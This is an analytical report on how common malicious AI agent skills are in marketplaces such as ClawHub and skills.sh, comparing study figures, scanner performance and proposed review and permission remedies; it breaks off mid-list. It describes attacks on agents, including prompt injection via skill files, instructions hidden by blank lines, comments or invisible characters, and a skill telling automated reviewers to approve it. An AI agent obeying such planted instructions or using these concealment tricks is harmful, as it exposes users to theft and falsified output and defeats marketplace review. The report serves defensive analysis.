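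About 70% of the skills had at least one elevated capability, such as running shell commands. About 49% carried a notable risk, but only 5.4% received a threat verdict (206 "malicious" and 132 "suspicious"). Four in five of the 1,621 skills with the highest exposure scores had a benign verdict, so a user who avoided every powerful skill would mostly be avoiding benign ones.

The 5.4% is the share of skills that were flagged, and a verdict only means that the model's score passed a threshold. The researchers had not finished reviewing the flagged skills by hand and do not report how many verdicts were correct. Roughly a third of the skills with a threat signal were offensive security tools, which both honest testers and criminals use. When the researchers rescanned 89 skills, the verdict stayed the same 84% of the time.

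They checked the benign verdicts more thoroughly, reading 140 randomly chosen benign skills in full, and found no missed threats. So with 95% confidence, at most about 2.1% of the 5,971 skills the model judged benign are threats, which means it could have missed up to about 125.

The result also depends on which listings are sampled. When the researchers expanded their ClawHub sample from 862 listings to 2,362, the share with a threat signal fell from 6.3% to 3.6%.

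### What the 26% and the 5% measure

The most frequently repeated estimate, that about a quarter of skills are vulnerable, comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), also the source of the fourteen vulnerability patterns. They collected 42,447 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp in December 2025 and kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and those whose repositories had disappeared.

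Pattern matching and a set of language-model filters picked out 12,847 candidates, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged each one in context. This left 8,126 skills, or 26.1%, with at least one pattern. To test the method, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. The tool had found 82.5% of the vulnerable ones (its sensitivity, *Se*) and cleared 94.2% of the others (its specificity, *Sp*). A standard formula corrects the measured rate *f* for both kinds of error:

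(*f* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) = (0.261 + 0.942 − 1) / (0.825 + 0.942 − 1) ≈ 0.265

The errors almost cancel out. Allowing for sampling and for the model's inconsistency, the researchers put the true rate between 23% and 30%. That is a reasonable estimate of the share of skills that have one of the fourteen patterns, but many of the patterns are ordinary carelessness. Almost half of the vulnerable skills had only low-severity patterns, such as a package without a fixed version.

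The claim that 5.2% of skills show signs of malicious intent comes from the same study. The figure is the share of skills with at least one high-severity pattern, and Liu, Wang and colleagues assigned each pattern's severity before looking at any skills. Downloading and running an outside script always counts as high severity, whether the script installs a well-known tool or a trojan. When the researchers examined the 87 highest-risk skills by hand, they found clear signs of malice in 23, or about a quarter. Many of the skills in the 5.2% may therefore not be malicious.

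This 5.2% is probably close to Pandey and colleagues' 5.4% by coincidence, though they treat the similarity as weak supporting evidence. One figure depends on a fixed list of patterns and the other on a model's score, the samples share only one marketplace (skillsmp), and neither team confirmed most of its cases.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a good scanner raises mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Suppose 200 of 100,000 skills are malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag 180 malicious skills and 4,990 harmless ones. Treating every flagged skill as malicious would put the malicious share at 5.2% instead of the true 0.2%.

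*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a paper on a library of skills for researchers, describes one cause of false alarms. A scan of the library produced 34 critical findings, and 28 came from three rules that flag packages for both reading an environment variable and contacting the network. A skill does both when it reads its own access key and calls its own service. The library's maintainers were judging their own work, but they acknowledge that one finding from a similar rule was genuine, and they fixed it.

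Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, went beyond alerts by running the suspicious skills. Their team overlaps with that of the 26.1% study, and they used the same two marketplaces. They worked in four steps:

1. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills.
2. Pattern matching and a language model selected 4,287 candidates.
3. The researchers ran each candidate in a sealed environment with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network connections and file access. Of the candidates, 762 did something suspicious.
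4. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

The reviewers identified 157 malicious skills, which is 0.16% of all the skills and 3.7% of the candidates. Their review is much better evidence of malice than a pattern or a score, because they could compare a skill's description with its behavior. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

The researchers call their count of 157 malicious skills a lower bound. They didn't run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and they limited each run to 60 seconds. To estimate what they had missed, they reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions. The same share of all 4,130 would add about 80 malicious skills and raise the rate to 0.24%.

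The same review leaves a larger uncertainty, because in 93.2% of the 413 cases the skill contained "dormant triggers" that had not activated within the time limit. The paper does not report how many of these would have done harm. If all of them were malicious, the rate would be about 4% instead of 0.24%. That is unlikely, since most of the unconfirmed skills that behaved suspiciously turned out to be benign tools, but the paper's figures do not rule it out.

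A second large scan gives a similar result. The detector in *MalSkills* (2026) examined 150,108 skills from seven registries and flagged 620. Manual review confirmed 400 of these, or 0.27% of all the skills examined. About 65% of the detector's alerts were correct, a far higher share than for the first-stage alerts in the sandbox study, because it flagged a much smaller share of skills.

*SkillsMetric* (2026) flagged risky content in 1.75% of 138,133 skills, using only the text of SKILL.md. The paper describes this as a lower bound on risky content because harmful code often sits in scripts, which the scan did not cover. The share of malicious skills could still be lower than 1.75%, because most of the highest-scoring skills turned out to be legitimate security tools when the researchers inspected them.

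### Checking flagged skills against their repositories

A scanner that reads only the skill may flag a server connection that makes sense in the context of the surrounding software project. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested how many flagged skills still look suspicious when the project is examined too. They collected 238,180 unique skills from ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub.

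In the marketplaces' published scan results, ClawHub's scanners classed 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, compared with 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Differences between the marketplaces explain only part of this variation, because scanners also disagree about the same skills. Five scanners all examined 27,111 skills on skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them (31%), but only one flagged 6,032 of those. All five flagged just 33 skills (0.12%). The reported rate for the same skills could therefore range from 0.12% to 31%, depending on how many scanners had to agree.

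Counting repositories instead of skills raises the rate again. The marketplace scanners flagged 19% of skills on skills.sh, but 46% of repositories contained at least one flagged skill. If each skill independently had a 19% chance of being flagged, a repository with only three skills would have a 47% chance of containing at least one flagged skill.

For the repository check, Holzbauer and colleagues started with skills that two tools had flagged: Cisco's scanner, with a high or critical rating, and their own analysis using GPT-5.3. This gave 8,153 skill-repository pairs. They excluded ClawHub, whose skills had no GitHub repository, and drew a random sample of 3,000, of which 2,887 were still available. A language model then compared each skill with the project's documentation and code.

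Only 15 combinations remained suspicious, or 0.52% of those checked. At that rate, about 42 of the 8,153 flagged combinations would be suspicious. Readers of the paper's abstract could wrongly conclude that 0.52% of all 238,180 skills are suspicious, which would be more than 1,200.

This result greatly weakens any earlier estimate that counts every alert as a malicious skill. Even when two tools agreed, the flagged skill usually had an innocent explanation in the context of its project. But the 0.52% figure can't replace ClawHub's 46.8%, because the check left out ClawHub, the marketplace with the highest flagged rate and the target of the ClawHavoc campaign. It also doesn't correct the 26.1% figure, because a benign project can still contain a vulnerable skill.

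The check may also have cleared some malicious skills. A combination stayed suspicious only if the skill matched its repository's code and the repository looked suspicious. The Paperclip attacker copied a genuine project's entire source code, so a skill in that repository could have passed. Such disguises are common. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), 82 of 131 confirmed malicious skills combined a benign cover story with a hidden payload. The repository check also gave its model at most three code files and 100 lines from each.

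To test the method, two researchers examined 18 flagged repositories by hand and judged all of them benign. With no malicious cases in a sample of 18, the malicious share could still be as high as 15% at 95% confidence. The sample supports the conclusion that most alerts were false, but it is too small to show that the remaining share is as low as 0.52%.

Holzbauer and colleagues also found a weakness that reading a skill's files would not reveal. On skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, 121 skills, including one with 2,032 downloads, pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories whose names a stranger could have taken over. Even skills with harmless contents were vulnerable. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent this.

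### How campaigns distort the counts

One person can upload hundreds of similar skills, and most studies count each of them separately. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills for MalSkillBench from 50 ClawHub accounts, but two of those accounts supplied 569 (81%). A single cryptocurrency-theft campaign accounts for 247 of the skills, and one account uploaded about 193 (78%) of those. The paper's abstract says this campaign dominates the sample, but it makes up only 35% of the 703 skills.

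The collection is skewed towards prolific attackers because the researchers began with skills named in public disclosures and then searched for others by the same accounts. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but the collection can't be used to calculate a prevalence rate because it has no matching total of skills examined. It may also miss attackers who publish one carefully made skill and never attract attention.

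Campaigns also affect the studies that do give rates. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute 54.1% of their 157 malicious skills, about 85, to one actor who impersonated well-known brands. Without that actor's skills, the confirmed rate would fall from 0.16% to 0.07%.

The estimated share of malicious skills depends just as much on the marketplace total used. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a March 2026 statement by Cisco that ClawHavoc had planted over 800 skills, roughly 20% of ClawHub. That percentage implies a marketplace of about 4,000 skills. Holzbauer and colleagues give ClawHub's size on 9 March as 18,412 skills, which would make 800 about 4%.

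Snyk's ToxicSkills study has problems with both the count and the total. Its technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), describes an automated scan of ClawHub and the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. Holzbauer and colleagues report that the scan covered 3,984 skills, of which 13.4% had a critical flaw and 36.82% had lesser flaws, such as access keys written into the code. Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand.

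Dividing 76 by 3,984 gives 1.9%, which is not a reliable rate because the 76 came from a historical copy of ClawHub that may have included skills outside the 3,984, and Snyk did not have time to review everything its scanner had flagged. Snyk counted each combination of author and skill only once, so new versions do not inflate the total, though a batch of near-identical skills still would.

The title of Snyk's announcement instead mentions 1,467 "malicious payloads", about nineteen times the confirmed number. 1,467 is 36.82% of 3,984, so the figure seems to be the count of skills with lesser flaws.

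### Ox Security's percentages

Ox Security's *Plug and Pray* report of November 2026 covers 542,207 software components, including ordinary npm and PyPI packages, MCP servers and skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company found prompt injection or tool poisoning (harmful instructions in a tool's description) in 22% of flagged MCP servers and 26% of flagged skills. Both percentages exclude components that Ox did not flag.

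The magazine does not report how many skills Ox flagged, so its account gives no overall rate. If Ox flagged 1% of skills, 0.26% of all skills would contain such instructions. If it flagged 10%, 2.6% would.

Ox found code that runs during installation or import in 16% of flagged MCP servers but in none of the flagged skills. The absence in skills is probably weak evidence of attackers' preferences, because installing a skill usually means copying a folder, and any bundled scripts run later. Ox also found instructions to send data out in 44% of the skills, presumably counting only the flagged ones.

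The magazine reports that 82% of MCP servers were malicious in their first observed version, which makes sense only as a share of the malicious servers. For that 82%, a user could not have discovered the attack by comparing the server with an earlier clean version, because Ox had never seen one.

### Which figures can be compared?

| Study | What it examined | Method | Checks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
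| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 skills from skillsmp and ClawHub | A model read all files; sandbox runs | 140 benign skills read in full; review of flagged skills unfinished | Capability: 70%; flagged: 5.4% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp | Pattern matching and language models | 200 skills labelled by hand | Vulnerability pattern: 26.1%; high-severity pattern: 5.2% |
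| Snyk | 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh | Automated scan | Manual review of some flagged skills | Critical flaw: 13.4%; confirmed malicious: 76 |
| *SkillsMetric* | 138,133 SKILL.md files | Automated scoring | Highest-scoring skills inspected | Flagged: 1.75% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub | Several scanners, then a repository check | 18 repositories inspected by hand | Flagged: 3.8–41.9%, depending on the scanner; 15 of 2,887 flagged combinations stayed suspicious |
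| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp | Pattern matching, then sandbox runs | Two reviewers for 762 skills | Confirmed malicious: 157 (0.16%) |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 skills from seven registries | Automated detector | Manual review of all 620 flagged skills | Confirmed malicious: 400 (0.27%) |
| Guo and colleagues | 703 malicious skills from ClawHub | Search from public disclosures | Two reviewers for every skill | No prevalence rate |
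| Ox Security | 542,207 components of four kinds | Not described by the magazine | Not described by the magazine | Shares of flagged components only |

The 0.16% and 0.27% figures are the most comparable because both studies began with a large collection of skills and ended with human reviewers deciding which were malicious. They suggest that reviewers could confirm roughly one to three malicious skills per thousand in the registries of early 2026. The true rate was probably higher, since neither team reviewed the skills its tools did not flag. The rate may also have changed, as the marketplaces are growing quickly. The two Liu teams found 15,082 skills on skillsmp in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later.

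The 26.1% figure counts weaknesses, so it should be compared with other counts of weaknesses rather than with malicious rates. It is compatible with a malicious rate of 0.16%, because a marketplace can contain many careless authors and few malicious ones. Scanner results such as 5.4% or 46.8% are useful mainly for estimating how many skills a marketplace would have to review.

None of these rates gives a user's chance of installing malware, because the studies count each skill once, whether it has no users or thousands. A campaign such as Paperclip reached a large audience with only a few skills on a trending list.

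## What would mandatory review catch?

If reviewers can confirm only one to three malicious skills per thousand, a marketplace has to check many harmless skills to keep the malicious ones out. It can check a skill before publication, scan it again later, put a warning on its page or block downloads. Mandatory review requires every skill to pass a check before publication. This is a stronger measure than a warning that users can click past or a scan that starts after people have installed the skill.

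### What ClawHub and skills.sh check

Until February 2026, ClawHub required neither a security review nor a digital signature, as Snyk points out. After the ClawHavoc campaign, OpenClaw arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, to examine every skill. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) describes the procedure:

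1. ClawHub calculates a hash of the skill and looks for it in VirusTotal's database.
2. If the database has no match, ClawHub uploads the whole package, and a tool called Code Insight analyses it.
3. ClawHub automatically approves a skill with a benign verdict, adds a warning to a suspicious one and blocks downloads of a malicious one.
4. ClawHub rescans all active skills every day.

Skill authors can appeal a false alarm, according to PCQuest's *AI agent skills are quietly becoming a major security risk*. In The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, calls the arrangement just "one layer" of security.

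ClawHub therefore has a compulsory scan but not quite mandatory review, because users can still install a skill that the scan marks as suspicious, and no person has to look at one it marks as benign. The scan is a partial exception to Li and colleagues' statement that the major community marketplaces require no review.

Code Insight uses a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to read SKILL.md and any scripts or resources it refers to. VirusTotal (2026) says the aim is to summarise what a skill does rather than what it is claimed to do, so a false description should mislead the scan less. But a scan that gives little weight to the stated purpose loses some of the evidence for judging a skill's behaviour. Downloading a program, for example, may be normal for a skill that installs software but alarming for one that formats text.

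At about the same time, skills.sh added scanners from the companies Gen, Socket and Snyk, according to Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026). The registry publishes the results. One audit page, skills.sh's *virustotal-automation* (2026), shows a "Pass" from Socket dated 16 February 2026 that covers malicious behaviour, security weaknesses, hidden code and suspicious patterns. The result appears to apply to one saved version of the repository, so a later change would need a new audit.

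A bad result evidently doesn't keep a skill off skills.sh, since Holzbauer and colleagues found thousands of flagged skills among its listings.

| | Check before publication | Later checks | Warning | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub until February 2026 | None | No automated scan | None | No automatic block |
| ClawHub since February 2026 | Automated scan of every skill | Daily scans | For suspicious skills | For malicious skills |
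| skills.sh | No pass required, judging by the flagged skills it lists | Scans by several companies | Scan results on the site | Vercel removed the Paperclip skills after a report |
| ChatGPT plug-ins (closed in 2024) | Automated and human review, according to Li and colleagues | OpenAI controlled access throughout | Not needed to withdraw a plug-in | OpenAI could end everyone's access |

The malicious Paperclip skills spent three weeks on the skills.sh trending list in July, when the site's scanners were already running. Some scanners may have flagged the skills, but the checks did not lead to a quick removal.

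### The case for a compulsory check

The simplest argument for mandatory review is that it would catch known malware. Once a database contains the hash of a malicious skill, a marketplace can refuse every identical copy with almost no effort. A changed copy has a new hash and must be analysed again, though it may still download a program that antivirus software recognises.

Review would also make attacks more work. Before February 2026, someone with a week-old account could fill ClawHub with near-identical skills. Under mandatory review, an attacker would have to prepare skills that pass, and each rejected upload would give the marketplace a reason to examine the account's other skills. Examining whole accounts would be useful because two accounts uploaded most of the packages that Antiy counted. Suppose a scanner caught one malicious skill in five, with an independent chance of detection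 for each upload, and ClawHub suspended an account after the first detection. An account would then have about a 0.1% chance of publishing thirty malicious skills undetected.

A scanner that misses one skill will probably miss others that are nearly identical, so their chances of being caught are not independent. An attacker can also run a publicly available scanner on skills before submitting them. Suspending accounts would therefore help less than the calculation suggests, although even a weak scanner can be considerably useful against someone who uploads in bulk.

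Suspension depends on knowing who is responsible. Ox Security could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. A marketplace could ask publishers to prove their identity, which would make it harder for a banned publisher to open a new account. Proof of identity would not help much against an attacker who steals an honest publisher's access token, as happened in the TrojanPony campaign, because the harmful files would arrive under that publisher's name.

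### Which threats are visible to a reviewer?

At publication, a reviewer has the skill's files, its name and some information about the publisher. The table sorts the nineteen scenarios in Li and colleagues' taxonomy by whether this material would contain evidence of the threat. The sorting is deduced from the scenarios' definitions. Threats in the top row leave such evidence, though a reviewer might not recognise it.

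| What the defence needs | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| One check of the submission | Typosquatting, hallucinated packages, direct injection, malicious scripts, deferred dependencies, remote code fetches, all three kinds of data exfiltration, memory file poisoning, configuration injection, prompt infection |
| A check of every update, or checks by other marketplaces too | Repository hijacking, post-installation modification, post-takedown replication |
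| A different measure | Ranking manipulation, the consent gap, unenforced declarations, indirect injection |

A single check could at least partly catch twelve of the nineteen scenarios. It would not catch the consent gap, because honest skills have it too. Reviewers also cannot inspect an invoice that a third party writes after the review, or judge downloads that automated accounts make later.

Mandatory review would catch less when skills use deferred dependencies or fetch remote code, because a reviewer cannot see what the script will receive later. AIR's experiment with a changing web page exploited this limit, and The Next Web reports that the scanners it got past included tools from Cisco and NVIDIA. The marketplace could refuse all such skills, but that would be a heavy burden on honest authors. A ban on all outside addresses would exclude about half of the skills in PromptArmor's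 sample.

The timing of a review matters as much as what the reviewer can see. The ClawHavoc skills contained their false prerequisites from the start, so a check at upload could have found them. The Paperclip skills turned malicious after publication, so only a check of the update could have found the harmful setup guide. According to TechRadar, Zenity Labs also found hundreds of reserved package names that it believes attackers were keeping for later. These packages were still empty, so there was nothing in them to review.

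An early review would often have come soon enough to catch malicious MCP servers, because most of those Ox Security found were apparently harmful from the first version it observed. But according to Infosecurity Magazine, 67% ran on infrastructure that the publisher controlled, where nobody else could verify the code. For those servers, a reviewer would have to trust what the operator said about the code, both at publication and afterwards.

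### How well do scanners perform?

A large marketplace cannot have a person read every submission, so mandatory review would depend first on scanning software. Guo and colleagues built MalSkillBench to measure how well such scanners work. It contains 3,944 malicious skills, of which 3,214 are machine-generated, 703 come from real attackers and 27 come from the scanners' own test collections. Its benign skills are 4,000 of the most downloaded on ClawHub.

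The researchers tested ten tools (the paper's text gives nine, but its results list ten). They ran two of the tools both with and without a language model, making twelve configurations, and the table shows six of these. Recall is the share of malicious skills that a scanner flags.

| Scanner | Method | Recall | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) |
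| Cisco, full mode | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) |
| Cisco, rules only | Fixed rules | 35.6% | 384 (9.6%) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Fixed rules | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) |
| VirusTotal | Several scanning engines | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) |

None of these configurations combines high recall with few false alarms. Guo and colleagues explain that a rule-based scanner needs something concrete to detect, such as a known program or a dangerous command, while many malicious skills contain only a plausible request. They add that a language model can flag such a request as odd, but many legitimate skills also install helpers, run commands or request access keys.

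Harmful instructions written in prose were the hardest to detect. AI-Infra-Guard found 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of those in prose, while Cisco's rules found 46.9% and 18.7%. AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's full scanner did worst on content manipulation, in which a skill makes the agent give false or biased output, finding only 35.8% and 32.1% of these skills. A skill can falsify an invoice total without a suspicious program or a stolen password, and honest skills also tell the agent what its output should look like.

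Sentry's full scanner found 97.6% of prompt injection attacks, so the paper's results do not support the claim in its abstract that the strongest scanner "collapses" on them. The scanner's main weakness is that it flagged almost a quarter of the benign skills.

The percentages may also overstate the importance of some missed injections. The benchmark included generated skills whose harmful instructions the test agent either followed or noticed and refused. When a scanner misses a skill that the agent refused to follow, it lets through an attack that at least one agent resisted.

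### VirusTotal's two results

VirusTotal, which ClawHub relies on, had a recall of 21.6% overall but 87.9% on the 703 real malicious skills. The difference comes from the ClawHub campaigns that dominate the real collection. VirusTotal recognised 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware, which made up most of that collection, but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials by other means and 3 of the 18 that sent out data.

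Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of what ClawHub's current check would catch. Guo and colleagues describe VirusTotal as a scan with several engines, so their test may not have included Code Insight, and ClawHub could do better on instructions than 21.6% implies. The 87.9% is probably higher than VirusTotal would score on a new campaign, because security companies had already published details of these attacks when the researchers ran the test.

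It is also hard to generalise from the four false alarms. The benign skills had already passed ClawHub's own screening, which removes many of the skills that VirusTotal might wrongly flag. They were also popular, and the average new submission may be less tidy.

Adding older scanners for software packages and prompt injection to Sentry's full scanner did not solve the problem. Flagging a skill whenever any tool flagged it was, at best, no better overall than using Sentry alone. Requiring three tools to agree cut false alarms to 1.2–1.6% of benign skills, but recall fell to about 36%. Package scanners check the code and injection filters check the text, but detecting a malicious skill often requires checking whether the two belong together.

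### A scanner that compares purpose and behaviour

Ou and colleagues designed SKILLLITE around that question. Fixed rules first collect every sensitive action in the package, such as reading credentials or contacting a server. A small language model then reads SKILL.md and lists the abilities that the stated purpose would reasonably require. For pdf-processing, these would include reading a PDF but not reading saved passwords. The tool attaches the surrounding text or code to each finding, and the model uses all of this to judge whether the package is malicious.

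The researchers tested SKILLLITE and several rivals on MalSkillBench, and then on 157 malicious and 299 benign skills collected from public registries.

| Scanner | MalSkillBench: recall | MalSkillBench: false alarms | Real skills: recall | Real skills: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKILLLITE | 86.9% | 5.1% | 73.7% | 4.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 91.1% | 23.0% | 87.3% | 16.7% |
| Cisco, full mode | 90.7% | 46.0% | 81.5% | 26.4% |
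| NVIDIA's SkillSpector, with a language model | 63.8% | 27.2% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| SkillWard | 60.7% | 0.8% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

SKILLLITE has the best balance between detection and false alarms in this test, though it missed about one in four of the real malicious skills. AI-Infra-Guard missed about one in eight but raised more than three times as many false alarms. SkillWard, which looked conservative but useful on MalSkillBench, missed almost all the malicious skills here. More than half of the real malicious skills came from one upload of near-identical brand impersonations, so a scanner that fails on that template will score very poorly.

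The tool's developers ran this comparison, and one of them, Wenbo Guo, also led the work on MalSkillBench. For fairness, most of the tools used the same small model as SKILLLITE, which may put products designed for larger models at a disadvantage. Even the rule-based results differ between the papers. Cisco's rules detected 35.6% of the malicious skills in the original study and 25.7% in this one, on the same benchmark. A marketplace should therefore test a scanner on its own submissions before relying on a published detection rate.

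The evidence that purpose matters is clearer than the evidence for the exact ranking. When Ou and colleagues removed the step that infers a skill's purpose, recall on a third collection fell from 96.1% to 29.2%. But the model infers that purpose from text the attacker writes. Ou and colleagues report that most of the remaining errors on real skills were missed malicious skills whose sensitive behaviour might seem to fit the stated function. For example, copying files to a server would fit the stated function of a malicious backup skill. They also exclude behaviour that appears only at runtime, so SKILLLITE would not have solved the problem of AIR's changing web page.

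### Malicious skills without malicious code

In its October 2026 analysis, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers*, VirusTotal examined 35,878 skills that people had submitted to its service and classed 6,637 as malicious. Of the malicious skills, 62% contained no malicious code and relied on plain-language instructions, so a review that checked only scripts could have missed around 4,100 of them.

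This seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding that prompt injection is nearly absent from real malicious skills, but they probably file most false prerequisites under another label. The two collections also come from different places. (The 6,637 are 18.5% of VirusTotal's sample, but people often submit files because they already suspect them, so this is not a rate for any marketplace.)

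Most of the malicious instructions were in plain view. Only 90 of the 6,637 skills, or 1.4%, concealed them from human readers:

- In 56 skills, a long stretch of empty lines separated the instruction from the visible documentation.
- In 28 skills, the instruction was in a comment that a web page does not display but an agent reads.
- In 6 skills, the author used characters that most editors do not show.

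The count includes only skills whose hidden passage was the one VirusTotal's system had flagged, so the true number could be higher. Some of the six skills with invisible characters were harmless demonstrations.

A person who carefully reads the web page may be less likely than a machine to catch these skills. VirusTotal advises reviewers to open the raw file, check the end, and remove invisible characters and long gaps before scanning. These checks take little enough effort that a marketplace could apply them to every submission. They also help language-model scanners, some of which shorten long files and may never reach the last line.

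A scanner based on a language model is also vulnerable to the hostile text it must read. One of the skills contained instructions for automated reviewers to approve it, along with a claim that an earlier audit had found it safe. VirusTotal does not report how often such passages succeed. A marketplace can at least treat an attempt to influence the reviewer as suspicious.

In the 98.6% without concealment, a reviewer could see the harmful sentence but would still have to recognise it as harmful. In one of VirusTotal's examples, the skill returned a false value for a malaria statistic. A reviewer looking for password theft could read that whole skill and find none.

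### What would 100,000 submissions involve?

Suppose a marketplace receives 100,000 submissions, 1% of them malicious, and uses a scanner with 84% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, which is close to SKILLLITE's performance on MalSkillBench.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |
| Benign | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,790 | 94,210 | 100,000 |

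Of the 5,790 flagged skills, 840 (14.5%) are malicious. If the marketplace blocks every flagged skill, it rejects about six honest submissions for each malicious one. If it only adds a warning, most of the warnings will be wrong, and users may learn to ignore them. It could instead send the flagged skills to human reviewers and publish the rest.

That last option may take less work than it sounds. Guo and colleagues cite reports of more than 500 submissions a day on the major platforms. At that rate, the scanner would flag about 29 skills a day. If each took 15 minutes to check, one person could finish in a little over seven hours. Fifteen minutes is a guess, and a skill with several scripts could take far longer. The marketplace would also have to check updates, and it may now receive many more submissions. Still, the work of checking flagged skills is a much weaker objection to mandatory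 review than the work of reading every submission.

The share of flags that are correct depends on how many submissions are malicious. If 0.2% are malicious, which is closer to the rates reviewers have confirmed, about 3% of flags will be correct. But when Koi examined ClawHub at the height of the ClawHavoc campaign, it found that about 12% of listings were malicious. At that rate, about 70% of flags would be correct. Mandatory scanning is therefore most efficient during a mass attack, when it is also most needed.

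The choice of scanner matters just as much. If 1% of skills are malicious, Sentry's full scanner would find 984 of the 1,000 malicious skills, but only about 4% of its flags would be correct. At VirusTotal's rates in the same benchmark, about 69% of flags would be correct, but 784 malicious skills would remain on the site. A marketplace with enough reviewers might reasonably choose Sentry's scanner, while one that blocks automatically would need something closer to VirusTotal.

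### What happened with Chrome extensions?

Google faced a similar problem with Chrome extensions. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal et al., 2015) describes WebEval, the system Google used to find malicious extensions in the Chrome Web Store. Over three years, WebEval identified 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of all submissions. The paper reports a detection rate of 96.5% and says Google removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation.

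This is good evidence that continuous review can remove a lot of malware from an open store. But fewer than 100 malicious extensions escaped immediate detection, and they infected more than 50 million users. Even if a marketplace quickly catches about 99% of malicious extensions, the ones it misses can do serious harm if a few become popular.

The figures come from Google's own staff, and a detection rate cannot account for malware that nobody identified. A skill marketplace with an equally good scanner would probably achieve less, because it lacks some of Chrome's advantages. A Chrome extension declares its browser permissions in a machine-readable file, which reviewers can compare with its behaviour. Google can also disable an extension on users' machines after finding that it is malicious, whereas the skill format has no way to recall an installed copy.

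Reviewers of skills should spend the most effort where an error would affect the most people. A marketplace could have a person review every skill before it enters the trending list, and again after each update while it stays there. This rule would have required a review of the six Paperclip skills on the day the attacker changed them. It would not stop every theft, but reviewing a small number of skills would cover a large share of installations.

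### Can a passed check do harm?

A pass may make users less careful. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* cites the TrojanPony skill that passed three automated checks as evidence that a green tick doesn't guarantee safety. A user who would have hesitated over an unknown publisher might have taken three green labels as proof that the skill was safe. If the scanners all miss the same kind of attack, passing three of them is little better evidence of safety than passing one.

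An imperfect filter still removes malicious skills. In the example of 100,000 submissions, if human reviewers judge all flagged skills correctly, the number of malicious skills on the site falls from 1,000 to 160. If users behave as they did before, and the missed skills are no more popular or damaging than those caught, the harm falls by 84%. The remaining malicious skills would each have to do more than six times as much damage as before to cancel that gain.

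Typical users seem unlikely to become that overconfident, since few read a skill closely even without a label. More plausibly, the skills that pass the scan are unusually harmful, because a capable attacker is more likely than a careless one to pass it, build an audience and choose valuable targets. Chrome's experience also suggests this. No published study measures how a pass changes what users of agent skills install, so the size of that effect is unknown.

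The argument about false assurance is stronger against a label such as "Pass" than against the check itself. A marketplace can block known malware without promising that everything else is safe. If it shows a result, it can give the date, the version examined and what the scan left out, such as linked web pages and later downloads. It can also say "No known malware in this version", which a scan can support, instead of "Pass", which encourages users to assume much more.

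## How could approval and permissions be repaired?

Review before publication can keep a malicious skill off a marketplace, but it can't stop a skill that passes and turns malicious later. The remaining protections are the user's approval and the limits that the runtime places on the skill after approval. Li and colleagues propose the main remedies, with defences for each of their seven threat categories.

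| Remedy | Scenarios it mainly addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Version-bound trust | Post-installation modification (T2.2), repository hijacking (T1.3) | A prompt after every update |
| Consent renewed only for significant changes | The same two | Someone has to define "significant" |
| Enforced capability declarations | Consent gap (T2.1), unenforced declaration (T2.3), data exfiltration (T5) | More work for authors, and some legitimate tasks fail |
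| Sandboxing matched to declared scope | Malicious scripts (T4.1), remote code fetches (T4.3), data exfiltration (T5) | Little protection where a skill needs broad access |
| Pinned dependencies | Deferred dependencies (T4.2) | Security fixes arrive later |
| Publisher signatures | Typosquatting (T1.1), repository hijacking (T1.3) | Identity checks for authors |
| Protected memory and settings files | Memory file poisoning (T6.1), configuration injection (T6.2) | A prompt when a skill has good reason to edit them |
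| Revocation of installed copies | Post-takedown replication (T1.5) | A shared identifier and someone with the authority to withdraw a skill |

Direct injection (T3.1) is missing from the table. Some defences train a model to trust one layer of text and distrust another, but a malicious SKILL.md is already in the trusted layer. The remedies can limit what the agent does after reading a harmful instruction, though they cannot stop the model from treating it as legitimate.

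### Approving a version instead of a name

Version-bound trust works in three steps:

1. When the user approves a skill, the runtime calculates a hash of all its files and stores it with the approval.
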